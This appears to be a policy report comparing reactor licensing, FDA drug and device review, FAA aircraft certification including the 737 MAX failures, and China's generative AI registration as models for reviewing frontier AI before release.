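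Both problems also affected Vogtle. Westinghouse was revising the reactor's design while the NRC reviewed the licence application. This was partly so that the building could withstand an airliner crash, a concern that arose after the September 2001 attacks. In October 2009 the NRC told Westinghouse that it had not shown the new outer building to be strong enough. The commissioners approved the revised design only in December 2011, and the licence followed within two months. A reviewer with an 18-month limit would have had to refuse the application or judge a building whose strength was still in doubt.

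### Deadlines and independence

Critics of the order, including former NRC chairs, fear for the agency's independence. Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The order tells the NRC to weigh the economic and security benefits of reactors along with safety, and to cut the staff of its outside expert committee to the legal minimum. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson. The remaining commissioners now have reason to think they could lose their jobs if they displease the president.

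The agency also has fewer people to meet the deadlines. The number of staff working directly on its programmes was due to fall by about 121, or 7 percent, in 2026, mainly through resignations. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, replied to such worries by telling reporters, "We are not rushing our work." He said that much of the technical basis for the new rules was more than a decade old.

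TerraPower's case is the best evidence that the NRC can work faster. The agency had no binding deadline, and its safety review cost 11 percent less than planned. But the NRC shortened its schedule in July 2025, two months after the order, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup came from political pressure rather than better methods or a good application. It is also too early to know whether the staff missed something, because the plant hasn't been built.

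To renew reactor licences faster, the NRC now often writes a short environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement. Neighbours then get no draft to comment on and no public meeting, so they must bring a formal legal challenge if they want a say in the environmental review.

### Test reactors by July 4

In May 2025 Trump also ordered the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026. Four met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Antares Nuclear was first, in June, and Aalo Atomics was last, on July 4, eight months after breaking ground.

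The programme beat its target, but the target was modest. Antares and Aalo ran their reactors at "zero power", producing almost no heat. Such a test checks calculations of how neutrons behave in the core, but it provides little evidence about whether the cooling system can remove heat in an emergency, which is the main concern in most serious accidents. The department also promotes the reactors it authorises, an arrangement much like the one Congress ended in 1974.

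These tests may still shorten later reviews. Under another October 2026 rule, companies can use data from the department's test reactors when they apply for a commercial licence (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). They must explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor in design, site or hazards. The NRC still judges the commercial plant's safety for itself under the final rule, although Trump had ordered it not to revisit risks that the department had already addressed.

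### What a reactor reviewer can rely on

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a fixed reactor design, and a company that changes its design significantly during the review bears the cost. A frontier AI model rarely stays current for 18 months. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, seven successors could appear in that time.

The engineer can also use equations, tested over decades, to predict how heat and neutrons will behave in a reactor that nobody has built. A new type such as TerraPower's has a shorter operating record to check those predictions against. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do, so its reviewers have to test the trained model and may miss an ability they did not think to test for.

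The safety goals give the NRC's staff a benchmark for deciding when to stop. Once they are confident that a reactor's risk is far below it, more questions add little. No government has set an acceptable yearly probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, and there are no failure records from which to calculate the actual probability. Reviewers of an AI system who have a deadline but no such benchmark may have to stop when time runs out, however much doubt remains.

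## Drug and medical-device review at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows far more than the nuclear regulator about how its past decisions turned out. It approves dozens of new medicines a year, and doctors, patients and companies report side effects for decades afterwards. Researchers can therefore check whether hurried decisions turned out worse than others, which they can't do with only a handful of reactors. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have drug review in mind. But the agency also reviews medical devices, including more than a thousand that use AI, and it lets some makers change their software later without a new review.

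### Years of trials, months of review

A company with a promising compound first tests it in cells and animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its results and a plan for the trial, then waits 30 days. If the agency does not object in that time, the trial may begin. The risk at this stage falls on a small number of closely watched volunteers.

The first trials test which doses are safe, usually in a few dozen people. The next ones test whether the drug shows signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients. The last and largest compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. Human trials typically take five to ten years, and about 90 percent of the drugs that enter them are never approved, as Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) note in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*.

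The company then submits an application, which can run to 100,000 pages. FDA staff take up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists examine the evidence, and inspectors visit factories and trial sites. In difficult cases the agency asks a committee of outside experts for advice. If the agency approves the drug, it also settles the wording of the label, which lists the dose, the suitable patients and the dangers for doctors. A hurried review can therefore do harm even when approval was the right decision, for instance if reviewers miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine and the label omits it.

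If a drug spends five to ten years in trials and one year in review, cutting the review to two months would shorten the total time by only 8 to 14 percent.

Shorter trials save more time. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must confirm the benefit afterwards. The agency approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. Early approval works badly if the regulator can't act quickly on later evidence.

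### The bargain of 1992

Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, a new FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She doubted the safety data and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still doing so more than a year later, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Her persistence kept the drug off the American market. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require companies to wait for FDA approval.

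No one enforced a deadline under the new law, and reviews grew long. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained more about how slowly the FDA approved drugs than about the drugs it refused. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay a fee with each application, about $4.7 million for a full one in fiscal year 2026. The agency uses the money to hire reviewers and in return accepts target dates for its reviews. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate new targets.

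At first the FDA aimed to decide within 12 months on a standard application and within 6 on a priority one, which is for a drug that would significantly improve on existing treatments. Congress shortened the standard time to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Since 2012 the FDA has counted the review time for new substances from the end of the 60-day filing period, so the target is about 12 months from submission for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. The agency aims to meet these dates for 90 percent of applications.

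No law forces the agency to meet the target for any one drug, and an application stays pending if the date passes. But Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that an agency with a poor record of meeting its targets risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid its reviewers' salaries. Finishing a late review doesn't improve that record, so the staff have less reason to hurry it than one that is still on time.

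The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average could stay well above the 10-month target because the target applies to each round of review. The FDA meets it by responding on time, even if the response is a list of missing evidence. The company may then need a year to supply that evidence, and a new review period begins when it does.

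The deal that set the review deadlines also paid for more staff, so the faster reviews don't show how much the deadlines achieved on their own. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. By 2008 fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, investigated whether the target dates had made approvals less safe. He published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 with the physician Jerry Avorn and Evan Zucker, then a medical student. They used the approval times of new drugs that the FDA had reviewed since 1950 to see how the timing changed when the deadlines were introduced. They then checked whether drugs approved under the deadlines had serious safety problems, meaning that the drug left the market or its label later gained a "black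 box", the FDA's strongest warning.

In Carpenter's original study, 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline had safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but replied that the agency's own records were also missing many, and he released his data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

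These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a hundred times. But if four of the 13 drugs had been counted by mistake, the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Economists at the FDA continued to dispute how robust the finding was.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues gives better evidence that deadlines change the timing of decisions. It covered 1,034 new drugs and estimated the likelihood of approval in each month for drugs still under review. Among priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had dropped nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the likelihood peaked in month 12 when the target was 12 months, and in month 10 after Congress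 moved the target to 10 months. It is hard to explain that shift by anything except the deadline, and there were no such peaks before 1992.

Among 337 drugs in the same study, those approved in the last two months before their deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with other drugs. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the second figure is less certain.

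Drugs approved near the deadline might have more problems because riskier drugs take longer to review, rather than because reviewers rushed. A reviewer might approve a drug in month seven if nothing looks wrong, but keep working until month ten if they have doubts. Carpenter's team compared the deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when no deadline applied, and still found more problems among the deadline drugs. This makes the alternative explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because much else about medicine and its regulation changed between the two periods.

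If haste is the cause, it may affect the label more than the decision to approve. The researchers found signs in advisory committee records that deadlines cut short the final discussions, in which officials settle the warnings and risk-management plans. A reviewer in that position needs a few more weeks at the end. A longer deadline for every drug would provide that time, but with major drawbacks. The study also doesn't show that medicines as a whole became more dangerous after 1992, because it compares approved drugs with one another and leaves out both rejected drugs and the patients who benefited from earlier treatment.

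### Approvals in December

Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues gathered thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 onwards. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with the 8.5 percent or so expected if regulators spread their work evenly. American approvals were also about 45 percent more common in the last ten days or so of a month than earlier in the month.

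Formal targets can't explain this pattern, since they differ from country to country and run from the date of each application. The FDA's reporting year can't explain it either, because it ends in September. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in East Asia but not in America or Europe. The economists conclude that officials like to finish pending reviews before a break.

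Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, and the excess was larger in years when December was especially busy. This doesn't seem to be because companies time their weaker applications for the rush. The economists worked out when each American drug was due for a decision, and those due in December were no more harmful than others. December drugs were also no more novel, which counts against the idea that officials leave the hardest files until last.

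The link to harm is less certain than the surge in approvals. The number of side-effect reports depends on how many people take a drug and on who chooses to report. The economists adjusted the American data for market size, but only roughly. Their strictest American comparison was between drugs approved in December and others for the same disease approved in the same year. The December effect in that comparison just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the European result was clearer.

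The economists also estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. For the lower figure, they multiply 77 December approvals a year by 1,200 reports per drug, count 20 percent of the total as excess (about 18,500 reports), and assume that 7.6 percent of those concern deaths. They attribute every excess report to haste, although a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. The estimate also leaves out the people whom earlier approval helped, and the economists say they cannot tell whether society gained or lost overall.

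One of their proposed remedies is to review drugs approved in the December rush again in early January, before they go on sale. Another is to cap each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. Abolishing formal deadlines would not solve the problem, because the end of the year would still lead officials to rush approvals.

### Decisions in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, announced the National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision one to two months after filing, much faster than the user-fee targets. To qualify, a product had to serve at least one of five national priorities, such as meeting a large unmet medical need, lowering costs or moving production to the United States. Each voucher applied to one application, and companies couldn't sell their vouchers.

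The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* saves time partly by starting reviews earlier. Companies send in parts of the application as they finish them, and reviewers begin before the last part arrives. The review team then presents its recommendation to a council of senior officials from across the agency, in a meeting similar to the tumour boards that hospitals use to decide on difficult cancer treatments. The legal standard for approval stays the same, and the FDA centre responsible for the product still formally makes the decision.

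By November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Nine of the twelve were:

| Product | Approved | What the agency had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | December 9, 2025 | American production of an established antibiotic |
| Hernexeos | February 26, 2026 | Wider use of a lung cancer drug |
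| Wegovy HD | March 19, 2026 | A higher dose of a weight-loss drug |
| Foundayo | April 1, 2026 | A new weight-loss pill |
| Otarmeni | April 23, 2026 | The first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss |
| Bizengri | May 8, 2026 | A new use of a cancer drug, for a rare bile-duct cancer |
| Casgevy | July 1, 2026 | A sickle-cell gene therapy for younger children |
| Lipfendra | July 17, 2026 | The first pill of its kind for high cholesterol |
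| Rasonque | By November 2026 | A new drug for pancreatic cancer |

Five of these nine were medicines the agency already knew. A reviewer assessing a higher dose of Wegovy can draw on years of experience with the lower one, so a fast decision there is weak evidence of how fast the agency can safely judge a new substance.

The FDA approved Hernexeos 44 days after the filing date of January 13. Foundayo, the first new substance in the programme, took 50 days. According to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026), its approval came 294 days before the ordinary target date of January 20, 2027. The standard target for a new substance is 12 months after submission, so the company had probably completed its application around January 20, 2026. Counted from then, the review took about 71 days, plus whatever time staff had spent on the parts that arrived earlier, which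 is still far less than the usual year.

Nobody knows yet whether the speed did harm. Black-box warnings and withdrawals usually come years after approval, and twelve products would be too few to reveal a modest increase in risk. The FDA did not consult an outside committee about Foundayo because, according to its approval letter, the application raised no controversial issues that would have benefited from outside discussion. The agency often skips that step for ordinary drugs too, but a target of one or two months leaves little time for it when reviewers do have doubts.

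Critics focused on who received the vouchers. The consumer group CSPI (2026) counted 10 of the 22 products as belonging to companies that had made drug-price deals with the White House. On April 18, 2026, President Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and six days later it awarded three. In BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, experts called the selection murky. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reports that even the industry, which stood to gain, asked for more openness. When senior officials choose which products to hurry and also sit on the council that discusses them, outsiders have good reason to ask whether politics affects the result, although none of this proves that the FDA approved a drug it should have refused.

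Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable itself almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The 1992 deal combined faster decisions with money for more staff, but the voucher arrived as the agency was losing people. In November 2026 the FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). When staff are short, prioritizing one drug can leave reviewers less time for the others.

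Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says it is still running. McGovern says career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the remaining drugs. The two most recent approvals, Lipfendra and Rasonque, did not go through the council. Rasonque took about as long as a breakthrough cancer drug normally does, so the voucher did not speed up every product on the list.

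### Devices and their clocks

A pill's formula stays the same for years after approval, but software may change within weeks, and the FDA's device centre has had to adapt to that.

Medical devices have their own user fees and target dates, which Congress introduced in 2002. The target depends on how risky and how new a device is.

| Route | Typical device | FDA's target, in days on its own clock |
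|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Much like a device already on sale | 90 |
| De Novo | A new kind of device with low or moderate risk | 150 |
| Premarket approval | High risk, such as a pacemaker | 180, or 320 if an outside panel gives advice |

The FDA's review clock stops for up to 180 days while a company answers questions, so a 510(k) review that meets its 90-day target can last nine months. The FDA and the industry also agreed on a shared target in calendar days, which includes the company's delays, to discourage both sides from blaming each other. For 510(k) reviews in 2026, that target is an average of 112 days.

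By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices. About three-quarters of them work in radiology, for example by marking a suspected stroke on a brain scan. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows its product is about as safe and effective as an earlier one. The maker often doesn't need to run a clinical trial, so going from finished software to sale can take months, compared with years for a drug.

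Most of these devices do not learn while hospitals use them. Instead, the maker retrains the software on new data and then sends out an update. If the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker needs a new clearance first. If not, the maker can record its reasons and release the update without one. The maker decides which case applies, and the FDA may not see its reasoning until a later inspection.

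Under this rule, a company that finds a way to reduce false alarms may have to wait four months before it can offer the improvement. The delay may lead it to save up several changes for one application or leave the old version in place. Meanwhile, patients get software that produces more false alarms than it needs to.

### Approving the next version in advance

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve future changes to a device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and the risks they could bring. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release any update that follows it without another application.

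Suppose a company applies for clearance to sell software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays of adults. At that point, the software finds 90 percent of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 88 percent of the other images. In a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays, 20 of which show a collapsed lung, it would find 18 and raise about 118 false alarms.

The company expects to reduce the false alarms by training on more images, so its plan allows retraining. The plan sets aside test images that the engineers may not use for training, including 300 X-rays that show a collapsed lung. A new version must still find at least 90 percent of these and must raise fewer false alarms than the original. It must also find at least 85 percent in each of several groups, such as women, patients over 75 and patients X-rayed on each brand of machine. The plan compares every version with the one that the FDA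 reviewed, because five updates that each lost two percentage points against the previous version could add up to a loss of ten.

The first update finds 91 percent of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 92 percent of the other images, which cuts the hospital's false alarms from 118 to about 78. It passes for every group. The company revises the label, tells its customers what changed and releases the update without asking the FDA.

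The second update raises even fewer false alarms and still finds 90 percent of collapsed lungs overall, but among patients over 75 it finds only 39 of 50, or 78 percent. Under the plan, the company therefore cannot release it.

For the third update, the engineers train the software to recognise pneumonia as well. The plan does not cover this new medical purpose, so the company has to apply again, which starts the 90-day clock. If it released the update anyway, it would be selling an unauthorised device.

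If the FDA reviewed each update before release, at an average of 112 days per review, the company could release about three versions a year. Under the plan, the FDA reviews the rules for accepting an update and leaves the company to apply them, so the company can release every version that passes the tests.

That division of work depends on good tests. The collection has only 50 X-rays of collapsed lungs from patients over 75. If the software detects the condition in 45 of them, or 90 percent, its true success rate in that group could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. A bigger collection would narrow the range, but images of rare conditions are hard to get.

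Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass. Suppose engineers train 20 versions that are all slightly too weak, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The team could then release that version in good faith. A careful plan therefore limits how often the company may use the test collection or requires it to add new images.

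Even a sound test measures only how well the software reads images, not whether doctors start to trust it too much or whether patients recover sooner. The company has to watch for such effects after release, and the FDA depends heavily on the company's reports.

All of this works because the product has one use and the company can say in advance what will change. The developer of a frontier model would find it hard to write such a plan, because an update such as Fable 5.2 improves several abilities at once, each with thousands of uses. A plan could still set limits for particular dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon, and require the developer to test every update against those limits.

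## Aircraft certification and review delegated to the manufacturer

With an approved change plan, a device maker checks its own updates against rules that the FDA has accepted. Aircraft makers do much more of the regulator's work. At Boeing, some employees approve parts of a design on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify every new airliner design. Flying became very safe under this system, but it failed to catch the flaw behind two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared AI models with aircraft.

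### From application to airline service

The FAA's *How it Works* divides certification into seven phases, beginning with a briefing in which the company introduces the aircraft. The company then applies for a type certificate, which approves a design. Next, the company and the FAA agree on the certification basis, a list of the safety rules the design must meet. If the aircraft has a feature that no rule covers, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

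They also agree on how the company will prove that it has met each rule, which is called the means of compliance. To show that a wing is strong enough, for example, engineers calculate the loads on it and then test a real wing at one and a half times the heaviest load they expect in service. Other rules call for inspections or test flights. For the aircraft's systems, engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

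If the evidence satisfies the FAA, it issues the type certificate. The company also needs a production certificate, which confirms that its factory can build aircraft that match the design, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. Once aircraft are in service, the manufacturer must report serious failures, and the FAA can order airlines to repair or ground every aircraft of a type.

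Certifying a new aircraft type can take five to nine years, according to the FAA. A derivative, a changed version of a certified design, typically takes three to five years and receives an amended type certificate. The company is still designing and building the aircraft for much of that time, so not all of it is spent waiting for the FAA's decision.

The FAA has no general deadline for its decision. However, an application to certify an airliner expires after five years unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start, according to the regulations as reprinted by the website CustomsMobile. A company that runs out of time can apply again, but it must then meet the safety rules in force on the date of the new application.

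### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA's certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Certifying a single airliner requires thousands of findings that a part meets a rule. The FAA has therefore delegated part of this work since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly told it to delegate more.

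When a Boeing engineer designs a bracket, a colleague with delegated authority, whom Boeing calls an authorised representative, can check the stress calculations and sign the finding for the FAA. The agency keeps some findings, particularly on new features, and supervises the rest. Boeing pays the representatives and, under the system it joined in 2009, also chose them and managed their work. At the time of the MAX crashes, roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 representatives.

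### A derivative of a 1967 design

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus began offering a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. An updated 737 would reach airlines sooner than an entirely new aircraft, and pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

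The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The FAA dates Boeing's application to January 2012. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, dates it to June 30 of that year. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017, so the review took 56 or 62 months. That is about as long as a derivative normally takes or slightly longer, so the FAA had not set an unusually short schedule.

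The MAX's status as a derivative reduced the scope of its review. The changed parts of a derivative, and any parts they affect, must in principle meet current rules. But the company may follow an older rule if the change is not significant, or if meeting the new one would be impractical or add little safety. Since 1982, newly certified types have commonly had a system that lists faults and helps pilots decide which to handle first. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. The agency has never settled how much the aircraft changed. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* describes the changes as "minor", while another version of the same page calls them "major". Both versions give the size of the changes as the reason for an amended certificate.

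One change was new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

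### What the FAA knew about the software

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judges the result "catastrophic" | Guidance assumes a response within four seconds. No evidence that the four representatives who knew of the test told the agency |
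| June 2013 | Employees plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and training. A representative agrees | No evidence that the representative told the agency |
| 2015–2016 | Representatives ask whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and whether pilots could cope with repeated activation | The agency does not hear of the concerns raised in 2016 |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a more powerful MCAS that also works at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asks to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | Officials agree to the removal without knowing about the redesign |

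The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and its test pilots flew with it. But the early version could move the tail surface by only 0.6 degrees at a time, while the final version could move it by 2.5. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to match. The documents also described the system in fragments, which made it hard to assess as a whole. In a settlement with prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

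On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give MAX pilots a procedure for such an emergency, but it let the aircraft keep flying. In December FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software.

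Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

### What the inquiries disagreed about

Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the government's transport watchdog found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The House committee's staff saw this as the main problem, because an aircraft model that met the rules had still crashed twice in five months.

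The international regulators traced part of the failure to the way the FAA reviews new versions of existing aircraft. They found that its method worked for separate changes but did not adequately examine how changes add up or affect the rest of the aircraft and its crew. They recommended that the FAA evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. A longer review with the same narrow scope could have missed the same flaw.

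In January 2020 a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded that requiring a new type certificate would not necessarily have made the MAX safer. This is plausible for MCAS, because the FAA would still have depended on Boeing's descriptions of it. It is less convincing for the cockpit warnings, because a new type would have had to meet the current rule on alerts, and confusing alarms made it harder for the crews to understand what was happening.

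The inquiries also differed on delegation. The House staff concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives, 39 percent of those who answered reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it. The international team also heard of such pressure but considered extensive delegation safe if the regulator stays closely involved. The FAA had not stayed closely involved, partly because its Boeing office had too few engineers and some knew little about key parts of the MAX.

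The record of 2015 and 2016 supports the more moderate view. Boeing's representatives had enough expertise to ask the right questions about MCAS. But they raised their concerns with colleagues who had a schedule to keep, and the rules did not always require them to tell the FAA. Delegated reviewers therefore need enough independence to raise a problem and a direct way to reach the regulator. Proposals for embedded evaluators in AI companies also try to provide both.

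### The reform law of 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to make any company seeking to amend an airliner's certificate disclose all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start. The company may still change the design later, according to the statutory notes on CustomsMobile. An early disclosure would not have revealed the 2016 redesign of MCAS, so the FAA also needs companies to report changes as they make them.

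The act also gave the FAA a say in whom companies appoint as representatives. Since September 2022, FAA policy has required companies to investigate any interference with these representatives and report the results, and has let the representatives speak freely to FAA officials at any time. The new rules could not add staff, though, and in February 2021 the watchdog had found that the agency was still short of engineers and lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives.

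One provision set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern alerting system. The two MAX models still awaiting certification, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, were not ready in time. Congress lifted the deadline for both after Boeing warned that it might cancel the MAX 10. In return, Congress required a system to deal with false sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings.

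### Eight years for the smallest MAX

Closer review coincided with much longer waits. The clearest comparison is the time from a model's first flight to its certificate.

| Model | First flight | FAA certificate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| MAX 9 | April 2017 | February 2018 | 10 |
| MAX 7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 101 |
| MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |

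When the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7, it said that it had carried out or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, alerts and safety analyses. In *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, Ryan (2026) reports that the MAX 10 was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act. The MAX 10 programme included nearly 1,000 test flights.

These figures overstate the delay caused by closer review. The grounding and the pandemic account for part of the time, and Boeing was slow to finish some of its own work. According to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026), flight tests were complete in July 2026, but only 32 percent of the system safety assessments were. The certificate came three months later, so the remaining assessments held up the MAX 10 after flight testing ended.

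Some of the delay also improved safety. Boeing had to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same flaw and were already carrying passengers. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 without waiting for the redesign, but withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

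But the long review also delayed a safety improvement. Congress had tied the upgrade of older MAX aircraft to the certification of the MAX 10. New 737s must therefore have the sensor and warning changes from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. If the FAA had certified the MAX 10 two years sooner, passengers on the older models would have had that protection two years sooner.

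The Alaska Airlines accident, by contrast, happened because workers had left out the bolts that held the panel, a mistake that no review of the design could have caught. The FAA capped Boeing's monthly production of 737s, and Quartz (2026) reports that the agency lifted the cap in October 2025.

### The case for keeping delegation

Most aviation regulators, including those in Europe, delegate certification work to manufacturers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in an exemplary safety record. In the five years before its 2019 report, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had had one passenger killed in an accident in more than a decade. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but a design flaw in the airliner did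 not cause the collision.

This record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying. It can't show that delegation made flying safer, because no comparable country certified its airliners without delegation, and better pilot training and accident investigation also helped. The average accident rate can also be low even when one design is unsafe. The MAX had two fatal crashes in about 500,000 flights before the FAA grounded it, a rate at least ten times the worldwide one.

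Delegation is also easier to defend because the regulator can withdraw it. In 2019 the FAA took back the final inspection and approval of each new MAX. The FAA let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. In the meantime, FAA inspectors had to do the work that Boeing's employees had done. A regulator can therefore credibly threaten to withdraw delegation only if it keeps enough skilled staff to take over the work.

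## China's registration of generative AI services

Since August 2023, companies in China have needed official clearance before they offer a chatbot or an image generator to the public. China therefore has more than three years of experience reviewing AI before release, which the United States began doing only in 2026. As at Boeing, the companies do most of the testing themselves, but officials also try out a model before its launch. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full procedure, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

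### Who must apply

Seven national authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude internal research and use. A company can therefore train a model and let its own engineers use it for months without review.

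Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", regardless of the model's size or abilities. The rules never define this phrase. Pi, Li and Singh (2026) find in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice it covers every public-facing AI service, including foreign ones.

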